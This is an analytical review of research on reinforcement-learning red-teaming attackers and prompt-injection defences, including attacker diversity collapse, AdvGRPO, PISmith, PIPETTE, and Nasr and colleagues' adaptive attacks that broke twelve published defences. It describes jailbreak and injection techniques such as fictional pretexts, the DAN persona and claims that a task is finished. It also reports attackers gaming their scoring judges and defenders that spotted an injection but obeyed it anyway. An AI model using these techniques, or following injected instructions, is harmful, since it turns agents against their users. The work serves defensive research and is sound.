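AdvGRPO can also train the target to resist attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues train in stages, which they call a curriculum. The attacker first practises single-message attacks against a fixed target. It can then move on to whole conversations, or to co-training, in which the attacker and a defender take turns learning.

The practice matters because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. When both models started untrained, the defender soon dominated, and a defender stops learning once it blocks every attack.

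During co-training, the attacker learns for ten steps while the defender stays fixed, and then they switch. Half of the requests the defender receives are harmful, and it earns 1 − A for its replies to those. The rest are harmless, and it earns a reward for relevant, detailed answers, so it can't do well by refusing everything. It earns nothing for answering an English request mostly in a non-Latin script, since switching languages could fool the judge.

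The next table compares defenders that all started as Qwen2.5-7B. Self-RedTeam trains one model as both attacker and defender, and AdvGame trains two models with preference optimisation. The first three columns give attack success rates. WildJailbreak imitates tactics that real users have tried, and DAN is a collection of older jailbreaks named after "Do Anything Now", a persona that supposedly has no rules. The last column shows how often the model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

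| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGRPO's defenders kept answering nearly all of these harmless questions, and their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. They were safe against plain harmful requests but much less safe against the jailbreaks in DAN and WildJailbreak. AdvGame did better on both collections, but it also refused more harmless questions, so some of its advantage may come from refusing more often in general.

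The larger attacker produced the safer defender. Across three runs per setting, removing the attacker's practice raised average attack success on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, and summing the rewards without first normalising them raised it to 30.4%. Results in both altered settings varied by about 15 percentage points between runs, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

All these defenders trained against single messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not report a defender trained against the attacker that holds conversations.

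### One crime novel after another

The attacker's lack of variety may explain the defender's weakness against older jailbreaks. After 200 steps of training with single messages, AdvGRPO's attacker almost always claimed to be writing a thriller or a crime novel. A defender trained against that pretext may not learn to resist jailbreaks that ask it to play a persona with no rules.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on the probabilities of individual tokens. The first was a bonus for entropy, which measures how uncertain the attacker is about its next token (−Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token). The second, OPEFO, adjusts each training update so that changes that raise entropy balance those that lower it. The team then sampled eight attacks for each test request.

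| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (self-BLEU) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance between attacks | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

With OPEFO, the attacker kept using novels. With the entropy bonus, it sometimes used documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but these still put the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional project. A slightly larger bonus made the attacker incoherent.

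Token entropy is a poor guide to variety of technique. Consider two attackers that write 20-token messages. The first always claims to be writing a novel, but picks among four equally likely words in five places. Its entropy is log 4, or 1.39, in each of those places, which averages 0.35 per token. The second uses its first token to choose between two completely different techniques with equal probability, and always words each technique the same way. Its entropy averages only 0.03 per token, so an entropy bonus would favour the first attacker even though it uses only one technique.

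Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude, as Sinha's team did, that rewarding success causes the narrowing. The reward for following instructions may also have contributed. They suggest giving the attacker several sets of strategy instructions as a simple way to increase variety, but they didn't try it.

### Measuring the loss over a whole training run

In November 2026, Chris Tava, also at Microsoft, published a replication, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B, but the defender was Phi-4-mini. The attacker's instructions suggested no techniques, and its only reward was for success, so a reward for following a strategy could not have caused any loss of variety.

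Each training round had two attacker updates and one defender update. For each attacker update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 requests. It then wrote eight on each of 26 other requests, which Tava used to measure the attacker's progress.

The measure, attack diversity retention (ADR), compares the trained attacker with its untrained self. Let d_b(u) be the average distance between the embeddings of the attacks on request b after u updates. Then

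ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

where both sums run over all the requests. If the distances for two requests fall from 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.10 and 0.20, ADR is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. Because the measure only compares attacks on the same request, an attacker can't raise it by changing the subject.

Tava trained three attackers and counted variety as reduced if ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacks remained effective. The table gives ADR, then the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender.

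| After | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1, 4% | 1, 0% | 1, 0% |
| 8 updates | 1.08, 42% | 0.84, 4% | 0.79, 35% |
| 16 updates | 0.67, 92% | 0.77, 38% | 0.79, 58% |
| 24 updates | 0.63, 85% | 0.61, 58% | 0.63, 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion after 24 updates. The attackers lost 37% to 39% of their initial variety while becoming far more successful.

ADR rose in both runs before it declined. In the first run, it jumped to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 after two updates. These early results alone would have suggested that reinforcement learning makes attacks more varied.

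Switching from one main technique to another could produce such a rise. Suppose the homework helper's attacker begs in 90% of its attacks and uses characters in the rest. Two attacks chosen at random then use different techniques 18% of the time. If training raises the share that use characters to half, two random attacks differ 50% of the time, and when that share reaches 90%, they differ only 18% of the time again. Tava's attackers did switch techniques. Early in training, 53% of successful attacks asked for the content in another format, such as a list or a translation, and 14% used a story or a hypothetical. By the end, 16% asked for another format and 63% used a story or a hypothetical.

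The final figures could exaggerate the loss, because Tava stopped training, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that all three runs had fallen below the threshold. ADR had recovered from a low point before, rising from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates in the first run. The last checks used newly drawn attacks, but from the same attackers and on the same 26 requests, minus one that lacked valid untrained attacks. Tava had also set aside 208 AdvBench requests and 172 from HarmBench for a final test but never ran it.

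The attacks also grew longer, up to about twice their original length in two of the runs, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length gave ADR values of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The confidence intervals were still entirely below 1, but they all extended above 0.75. The evidence that the attacks lost some variety on these requests is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lost at least a quarter of it.

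Runs with similar ADR values could also have quite different mixes of techniques. At the end of training, stories and hypotheticals made up 79% of successful attacks in the first run but 32% in the third, where three other techniques were also common. These shares are rough because an automatic labeller assigned each attack to the closest of seven descriptions, but the third attacker would probably be more useful to a tester.

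The experiment can't show whether co-training contributed to the narrowing, because Tava did not train an attacker against a fixed defender for comparison.

### An attacker for any goal

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. The NVIDIA team wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in ordinary language, including goals it had never trained on.

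A large model first turns each goal into a list of specific examples, a list of ways to disguise a request and a marking scheme. If the goal were to elicit swearing, an example might be an insult and a disguise might be a script for a school play. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model, receives the goal with one example and one disguise, then writes a message. A judge uses the marking scheme to decide whether the message worked.

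Training with GRPO on 36,220 of these prompts raised the attacker's success rate on familiar goals from 33.89% to 85%. On new goals, such as getting a model to write code that imports nonexistent software packages, its success rate rose from 20.87% to 29.35%. Another trained attacker reached 37.8% on the new goals. Pattern-matching programs scored these attacks, and they sometimes missed successes or counted harmless replies as successes.

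Untrained attackers produced slightly more varied attacks on average than the best trained attackers did, which agrees with Tava's finding. But among the trained attackers, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied attacks.

Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for variety. In one setting, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on familiar goals but more often on new ones, and its successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. In another, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. They ran each setting only once and gave the two rewards equal weight, so they can't say whether better tuning would have prevented the collapse.

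This reward was also oddly designed, because it depended on how much the attacker's attacks differed from a fixed set that the untrained model had written. An attacker could earn it by changing all its attacks in the same way, without making them any less like each other.

### How both findings can be true

Tava followed each attacker through training, whereas Padmakumar's team compared different attackers after training. Two attackers might each start with an average distance of 0.30 between its own attacks. If one ends with 60% success and a distance of 0.15, and the other with 85% and 0.25, both have lost variety, but the more successful one has kept more of it.

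They also measured different kinds of variety. Tava gave the attacker the same prompt eight times, so any variety had to come from the attacker. Padmakumar's team gave the attacker a different mix of examples and disguises each time, then compared its attacks on a broad goal, such as insults. An attacker that followed these instructions closely would look varied, and it would also succeed if the disguises worked.

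Counting only successful attacks could have the same effect. An attacker that succeeds on most examples will cover more subjects in its successes than one that succeeds on only a few. Song's team found that embeddings depend much more on the request than on the technique, so a more successful attacker could look more varied even if all its attacks used the same trick.

Measurement may not explain the whole difference. The prompt for Padmakumar's attacker suggests a technique, so the attacker doesn't have to come up with one. The high-level policy in *There are Levels to It* plays a similar role, and that attacker was also more varied and more successful than the version without it. If something other than the message-writing policy keeps changing the technique, that policy can learn to use several techniques well instead of settling on the easiest.

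CoFiBreak gives this view some support, since its reward for rare techniques also discourages the attacker from settling on one technique. In a test on 30 requests, removing that reward lowered variety from 0.259 to 0.235 and first-attempt success from 66.7% to 57.3%. But when Song and colleagues roughly doubled the weight of all the variety rewards, success within five attempts fell from 93.3% to 73.3%. Some reward for variety seems to help the attacker find techniques that work, but too much seems to lead it away from them.

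A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Someone could give each of Padmakumar's trained attackers the same example and disguise many times, then change only the disguise, and count the techniques in the attacks. If the technique changed only with the disguise, the variety would come from the prompt.

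## PISmith, RL-Hammer and PIPETTE: whether more attacks make a better defence

Developers train models to resist the attacks that an automated adversary finds. If the adversary repeats itself, the model may learn to resist one trick and little else. AdvGRPO's defenders, for instance, were weak against older jailbreaks after training against an attacker that nearly always claimed to be writing a novel. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology reported a more direct test on prompt injection. They trained copies of one model on attacks from two attackers, RL-Hammer and the newer PISmith. In most set-ups, training on the larger set of attacks produced a weaker defender.

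### PISmith: learning from rare successes

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) is for targets with strong defences, where nearly every early attempt fails. RL-Hammer addresses this by training on an easier target at the same time. *PISmith* instead trains on the resistant target alone and changes GRPO in two ways.

The first change keeps the attacker exploring. When successes are rare, GRPO reinforces the few prompts that happened to work, and the attacker soon writes little else. PISmith therefore adds an entropy bonus, but only when entropy falls below a cap, such as 0.5. Without the cap, the bonus would push the attacker into writing random text. The bonus is largest while attacks are failing and shrinks as more succeed.

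The second change gives rare successes more weight. If r̄ is the current success rate and τ is a threshold, then whenever r̄ is below τ, PISmith multiplies the advantage of each successful attack by

γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1)(τ − r̄) / τ

Suppose γ_max is 5, τ is 0.5 and one attack in a group of eight succeeds. GRPO gives the success an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38, so the seven failures together equal the success in magnitude. PISmith multiplies the success's advantage by 4, to +10.6. If all eight attacks fail, there is no success to multiply, so the second change depends on the first to produce some successes.

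Yin and colleagues trained PISmith on 100 question-answering examples against the hardened Meta-SecAlign-8B and tested it on 13 benchmarks.

| Attacker | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| PISmith without the entropy bonus | 9% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |
| PISmith without the extra weight on successes | 57% |
| PISmith | 87% |

RL-Hammer used the same starting model and 100 examples as PISmith, far fewer examples than in its original experiments. The gap was widest on a passage-retrieval benchmark, where PISmith succeeded 87% of the time and RL-Hammer 6%. On a benchmark whose users ask for only the answer, the figures were 61% and 1%. On InjecAgent, the benchmark from RL-Hammer's own paper, the two were much closer, at 95% and 86% against GPT-5-nano.

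PISmith is clearly an effective attacker, but its attacks may not be very diverse, because its bonus rewards uncertainty about tokens rather than variety of strategy. A similar bonus moved AdvGRPO's attacker from novels to screenplays and documentaries, which are nearly the same strategy.

### The bigger set lost

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes the November experiment. Both attackers targeted Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 tasks. The team then used reinforcement learning to retrain the model on each attacker's successes, and tried three attacks that were new to both retrained models. The bottom row of the table gives the result for the most successful of the three.

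| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks broken | 385 (68.75%) | 187 (33.39%) |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Working attacks per broken task | 18.5 | 22.9 |
| Worst hijack rate after retraining | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

The team chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the hijack rates are a poor guide to everyday risk. RL-Hammer's smaller set of attacks produced the better defender in three of the four set-ups the team tried.

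The gap of 20 percentage points is uncertain. If the two results were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to +41 points, which just includes zero. Both defenders faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be better. If attacks succeeded against only the PISmith-trained defender on eight tasks, and against only the other defender on none, chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. If the counts were 12 and 4, the gap would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

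These results don't account for random variation in training. Some versions of AdvGRPO's defender varied by about 15 points between runs, so a second defender trained on the same attacks could score quite differently. Taking the worst of three attacks makes sense for security, because a real attacker can choose which one to use, but it also lets one unusually effective attack determine the result of the comparison.

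The other set-ups add only a little evidence. If the two sets were equally good and the set-ups were independent, RL-Hammer's set would still do better in at least three of four set-ups 31% of the time.

PISmith's set had two-thirds more attacks and covered twice as many tasks, but there is little sign that it produced a better defender. Anyone who advertises a model as hardened against thousands of successful attacks should therefore have to report more than the number of attacks.

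### Is repetition to blame?

According to Zorz, the team attributes the result at least partly to attackers that find one trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, and reuse it on task after task. By the team's own measure, both collections added little new coverage after the early part of training.

That would explain why the extra attacks added nothing, but not why the larger set did worse, unless PISmith's attacks were narrower than RL-Hammer's or repetition itself does harm.

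There is some evidence that training on more attacks can make a model more vulnerable to some kinds of attack, even when it helps overall. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained Qwen3-4B on fixed attacks plus RL-Hammer's, which had clustered around two templates. Even with this repetitive training data, the average attack success rate over five unseen families of attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, though the rate for one of those families rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

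The two sets of attacks also differ in ways other than variety. PISmith's covers about 200 more tasks, presumably including harder ones, and has fewer attacks for each. The attacks may also differ in wording, length and strength. RL-Hammer's techniques might happen to resemble the three test attacks more closely, which would make its set more useful for training the defender.

### Paying the attacker for new techniques

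The team's system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward when it succeeds with a technique it hasn't found before. An attacker that only changes capital letters, as RL-Hammer did when its reward measured wording, should get no extra reward.

An earlier system from the same three institutions, RETA, has a similar reward, and He and colleagues explain how it works:

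1. A language model reads each injection and writes a short description of its technique.
2. The system turns the descriptions of known successful techniques into embeddings and learns a "dictionary" of basic techniques from them. It can then approximate any description as a mixture of a few dictionary entries.
3. For a new injection, it picks the entries that best approximate the description. A language-model judge scores from 1 to 5 how fully those entries explain the technique.
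4. The attacker earns 1 − (score − 1)/4 for variety, alongside its reward for success.
5. After every 50 training steps, the system adds successful attacks that scored 1 or 2 and learns a new dictionary, so those techniques earn less from then on.

For example, an attacker might want the assistant that summarises a soup recipe to write a poem about turnips. If the known attacks all claim that the summary is finished, another attack that does so might score 5 but earn nothing for variety. An attack that disguises the request for a poem as an item on a to-do list might score only 2 but earn 0.75 for variety.

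RETA also gives this reward to failed attacks, but only successful attacks enter the dictionary. An attacker could therefore keep getting the reward for an odd technique that never works, although success carries more weight in training. PIPETTE prevents this by requiring the attack to work.

He and colleagues tested the reward by training a new defender on the attacks from each 50-step stretch of the attacker's training. Without the reward, an unseen attack succeeded 20% of the time against the first defender and 25% against the fifth. With the reward, the rate fell from 50% to 20%. That fall is encouraging, but it is large mostly because the first defender did so badly, and the fifth only matched the first defender from the run without the reward.

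### A defender that checks its own actions

PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns. Before each action, the defender has to check whether the action serves the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite. For example, an assistant summarising a soup recipe has no reason to write about turnips, however the injected line is worded.

RETA's version has the defender point out anything in the latest tool output meant to redirect it, then justify its next step from the user's task alone. A judge scores this reasoning, and the defender earns separate rewards for resisting the injection and for finishing the user's task. Without the reward for finishing, a defender could score well by abandoning the task whenever something looked suspicious.

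The check doesn't always work. He and colleagues found cases where the model correctly identified an injection while reasoning and then carried it out anyway. In others, it refused to use outside data that the user's task required.

PIPETTE's results are good. Ready-made injections on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries broke at most four of the 40 weak tasks (10%) on any of the three models tested this way. With no attack, the hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks, up from 61.86% before training. Those percentages match 63 and 60 tasks out of 97, the number in RETA's tests. This suggests that training did no damage, but a gain of three tasks is too small to show that it made the model more capable.

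It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the variety of attacks, because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the defender's training. In RETA's experiments, adding the reasoning check to otherwise ordinary training cut the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%, and that of an evolutionary search from 40.0% to 27.5%. A defender with this check might do well even if it were trained on fairly repetitive attacks.

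### Who decides what counts as a technique

Rewarding new techniques requires a way to tell techniques apart, and deleting near-copies isn't enough. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* counted attacks as near-duplicates if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.95, but most attacks weren't counted even after training had narrowed the attacker's range. Two paraphrases of the same template can easily fall below that cutoff.

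One alternative is the attacker in *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which needs no training and works through a fixed list of 132 sub-techniques, grouped into 34 techniques. A language model writes an injection for each sub-technique and reworks the ones that fail. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, this attacker succeeded in 42.9% of cases, and 31 of the 34 techniques worked at least once. When the same system spent the same number of attempts refining one strong hand-written attack, it succeeded in 67.0% of cases but with only 20 techniques, so a developer who looked only at success rates would choose the less varied set of attacks.

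Those totals depend on which list of techniques is used. Damianakis and Psounis took theirs from *SoK* (2026), which also maps a rival scheme of 35 techniques onto its own categories. The categories don't match one to one. The rival scheme treats formal language and the use of synonyms as separate techniques, while *SoK* counts both as rewording. Conversely, *SoK* divides the rival scheme's single category of "scenarios" into fiction, emergencies and special modes. An attacker that switched from a gladiator fight to an emergency would therefore earn a reward for novelty under *SoK* but not under the rival scheme.

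RETA avoids a fixed list by learning its categories, but a language model still describes the techniques, names the dictionary entries and judges whether they match. In RL-Hammer's experiments, GPT-4o-mini treated the same injection as a different strategy when it followed a different irrelevant question, which is some reason to distrust such judges. An attacker could learn to fool PIPETTE's sorting in the same way, and would be rewarded for it during training. Having people read a sample of the supposedly new techniques would take little work and would show whether this happens.

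### An experiment on variety alone

Damianakis and Psounis leave it to future work to train defenders on different attackers' collections of attacks, with equal training budgets, and compare how they perform against new adaptive attacks. Equal budgets would remove the difference in training effort, but the collections would still differ in tasks, wording and strength.

A cleaner test would draw every training set from one pool of working attacks that people have labelled by technique. One set might have 2,000 attacks spanning two techniques, and another 2,000 spanning ten. Both would cover the same tasks, and their attacks would be similar in length and in success against the original model. Two sets of 500, built in the same way, would show whether more attacks help when the number of techniques stays the same.

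The researchers would train several defenders on each set, without any reasoning check, and test them only on techniques missing from all the sets. They would also have to repeat the two-technique condition with different pairs, in case one pair happened to resemble the test attacks.

They would also need more than 40 test tasks. At hijack rates like those in the November experiment, detecting a 20-point difference with 80% probability takes about 90 tasks per defender, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 360. If variety matters more than quantity, going from two techniques to ten should help much more than going from 500 attacks to 2,000.

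## Twelve defences tested with gradient, reinforcement-learning, search and human attacks

Developers often test a defence with attacks written before the defence existed. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, took twelve published defences and fitted an attack to each. Developers of most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The fitted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The team published the work at USENIX Security in 2026.

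### Why the attack has to fit the defence

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Suppose the homework helper's developer adds a filter that blocks any message about pirates. The developer tests it on a hundred old pirate requests, and none succeeds. A pupil who hears about the filter then asks for a swearing parrot instead, and the helper swears. The old requests could not have revealed this weakness, because nobody wrote them with the filter in mind.

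Variants of simple, known attacks kept breaking published defences for image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues think tests of language models are now worse than tests of image classifiers were a decade ago. Many tests reuse a fixed collection of old jailbreaks. Others run a generic attack such as GCG with little compute and without adapting it to the defence.

In one experiment, a search attack with no information about how the MELON defence worked succeeded against it 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. When the attack used full knowledge of MELON's design, the success rate rose to 95%. Most of the attack's success therefore came from extensive search, and knowledge of the design removed most of the remaining protection.

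The team also assumed that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They wanted to find out whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break, and security researchers normally assume a capable attacker who knows the system's design. Some protections, such as good encryption, do work because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day doesn't offer that kind of protection.

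This assumption limits how far the results apply to everyday risk, because a real attacker may have less money and patience. It mattered less in the search experiments, where successful attacks typically took far fewer queries than the 256,000 model runs of GCG's standard search. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 46 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 38 and 110 against GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence.

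### The four attackers

The gradient attack was GCG, which the team ran as its inventors had described it.

The reinforcement-learning attacker was a proprietary language model without safety training. It received the methods section of the defence's paper and wrote an attack, then used the target's reply and a score to write the next one. Each session lasted five rounds, and only its best score counted. The team ran 32 sessions for each case, or 160 attacks, and updated the attacker with GRPO. Wen's team also used GRPO for RL-Hammer, but RL-Hammer cannot revise an attack after seeing the reply.

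For most defences, the score included the probability the target model assigned to the attacker's desired words. This gets around sparse reward but requires access to those probabilities.

The search attack was a genetic algorithm in which a language model writes the mutations:

1. The program keeps a pool of earlier injections, divided into separate populations. Within each it sorts them into cells by length and by how much they differ from the others, and keeps only the best injection in each cell.
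2. It picks some of the best injections and some random ones, and shows them to Gemini 2.5 Pro together with their results. Gemini writes eight new versions.
3. The program tries each new version on the target. Another language model reads what happened, comments on it and gives a mark from 1 to 10.
4. The new injections join the pool, and the process repeats for up to 800 queries.

The cells stop one early success from filling the pool. If a short injection scores 8 and a long, unusual one scores 4, both stay in the pool, and a later mutation can build on the long one. GCG, by contrast, carries a single suffix from step to step.

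The scores also deal with sparse reward. The team found that the target's probabilities didn't help here, although the reinforcement-learning attacker used them. The choice of algorithm doesn't seem to matter much. A simpler version with a single pool did worse in a few settings, but the team doubts that the difference is important.

The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges combined an ordinary user's task with a goal for the attacker. Participants typed an injection, watched the AI agent's reasoning and actions, and learned whether they had succeeded. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the participant with the shortest successful injection on each challenge won $200. The organisers hid the names of the models and did not tell participants which defence, if any, they were facing.

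### Results by type of defence

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They used reinforcement learning on four defences and search on the other eight, which people also attacked. They used gradients on one of the twelve. This was enough for their purpose, since one successful attack shows that a defence isn't robust. But it is a poor way to rank the methods, partly because no defence faced both reinforcement learning and search.

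The benchmarks differed too. The team mostly followed the tests that each defence's inventors had used, and warn against comparing the numbers across defences.

**Prompting defences** add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which parts of the input to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the team reports that its search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. RPO uses gradients to find a prompt that protects against jailbreaks. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time, and GCG attacks 96% of the time.

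**Training defences** change the model's weights. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ, an earlier defence against prompt injection, and on every jailbreak request against circuit breakers.

**Filters** are separate models that look for attacks in the input or the output. The team tested Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro behind the filter, the search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% of the time against each of the other three.

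**Secret-knowledge defences** rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. DataSentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while it reads suspicious text, and its inventors reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr's reinforcement-learning attacker bypassed it in every case. The team measured that result differently, by how accurately the target did the attacker's task. The target's accuracy was above 80%, about the same as with no defence. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its actions in the two runs.

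The table shows how the search attack performed on 80 AgentDojo cases. The fixed attack is one standard template, and the last three columns give the search attack's success rate on three models.

| Added defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Search, Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 99% |
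| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 64% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 82% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 84% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded in three cases out of four. Anyone who tested only with the fixed attack would have called the model safe.

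Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness is nearly true on Gemini but less clear on GPT-5 Mini, where spotlighting coincided with a drop in attack success from 75% to 47%, or about 22 of the 80 cases. Some of this drop may be luck, because the search varies a lot from run to run. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they didn't try it.

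PIGuard looks like the strongest filter in the table, but Gemini completed only 39% of its users' tasks with it, compared with 74% with no defence. Protect AI's detector lowered Gemini's completion rate just as much and stopped far fewer attacks.

The twelve defences leave out systems such as Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which would have done better. These systems fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside material, so an injection can't add a step. The team notes that such designs suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful. It left them out because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, so its finding that every defence failed applies to defences that let the model decide what to do after it has read the attacker's text.

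### What the results say about gradients

Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. The programmer Simon Willison goes a little further in *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), calling gradient attacks the least effective of the three automated methods.

The experiments give little support to that ranking. The team tested GCG only against RPO, where it came within two percentage points of reinforcement learning. On a test of 200 requests, that would be a difference of four. The case against gradients rests on what the team knew from earlier work, including how much computation the search takes and how difficult it is to make small changes to discrete text. Their decision to use GCG on only one defence reflects that judgement, so the decision isn't further evidence against gradients.

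The experiments show that language-model attackers can adapt to a defence. Against DataSentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker scored poorly early in training, then found a few attacks that partly worked and improved quickly. It ended with a precise string that exploited details of DataSentinel's design. Against other defences, it improved more gradually.

The attacker was flexible enough to tailor its answer to the defence, which a fixed template can't do, but rigid in settling on one answer. Mode collapse within a run is therefore compatible with adapting between runs. This attacker would suit a developer who wanted to know whether a particular defence works, but not one who wanted a list of the defence's weaknesses.

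The search produced more variety, trying encodings, several languages, file formats and disguises without a person suggesting them. The team noticed no completely new strategy that wasn't already in the literature or on the internet, but this was an informal impression, as they didn't sort the attacks by technique or count them. Damianakis and Psounis similarly complain that the designers of most prompt-injection attackers aim for success with few queries and leave variety implicit.

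### A crowd against one search

The search and the competition shared 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), while the human participants succeeded in all 29.

In the human figure, a scenario counts as broken if any participant broke it. Each scenario usually had many attackers, though fewer than 500 because most participants didn't attempt all of the scenarios. If 300 people working independently each have a 1.5% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%, so the human figure can be nearly 100% even if almost everyone fails.

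The search and the human attackers also had different numbers of attempts. The search had a single run of 800 queries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues say people were more efficient because the best participant needed as few as 50 queries, but this count leaves out everyone else's failed attempts. If 200 people made 50 attempts each, they would have used 10,000 queries in total.

Individual submissions often had a low chance of success. In one challenge with prompt sandwiching, 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini at its medium reasoning setting, compared with 12% against Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on.

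These rates are a bad measure of the defences. In the PromptGuard challenge, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without the filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. The filter presumably didn't help the attackers. A different mix of people may have attempted the two versions, or the same people may have got better.

Comparing the search with individuals is fairer. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the search beat the other two people. The search was therefore about as good as a dedicated competitor. However, three people are too few to show how good a typical expert is, and they didn't spend equal effort on every scenario.

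In some respects, the human attackers had a harder task than the automated search. They didn't know which defence they faced, whereas the search received a filter's verdict and confidence score as feedback. The competition's scoring also required the agent to finish both the user's task and the attacker's, though the team dropped that condition when it reported the human results alongside the automated ones.

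The nine scenarios that only people broke matter most for the question of rigidity. If the search failed there through bad luck, running it again would help. With a 69% chance of success on every scenario, three independent runs would break 97% of them. If the search failed because Gemini kept proposing the same unsuitable ideas, further runs would fail too, and the crowd's advantage would come from having many people who think differently. Nasr and colleagues expect several runs to help considerably because the results vary so much. They didn't do the extra runs or report which techniques people used in those nine scenarios, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

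The result supports keeping human testers. Whatever the reason, one run of a strong search missed almost a third of the weaknesses that people found, and a company that relied on that run alone would have passed the affected systems as safe. The team advises companies to tell their human testers about every defence in the system, and suggests that researchers who propose a defence spend some time trying to break it by hand.

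### When the attacker fools the judge

Nasr's reinforcement-learning attacker, like RL-Hammer, sometimes exploited its scoring rule. In one StruQ test, the attacker could choose both the phrase the target had to produce and the text around it. It learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score because language models tend to continue a repetition. The higher score did not show whether StruQ worked.

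Nasr and colleagues warn that safety classifiers are also machine-learning models and have the same kinds of weakness as the targets. They therefore checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had succeeded by exploiting the scoring.

In the competition, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task. The program sometimes made mistakes, so human judges ruled on appeals. Appeals probably corrected only the attacks wrongly marked as failures, because participants had no reason to dispute a success.

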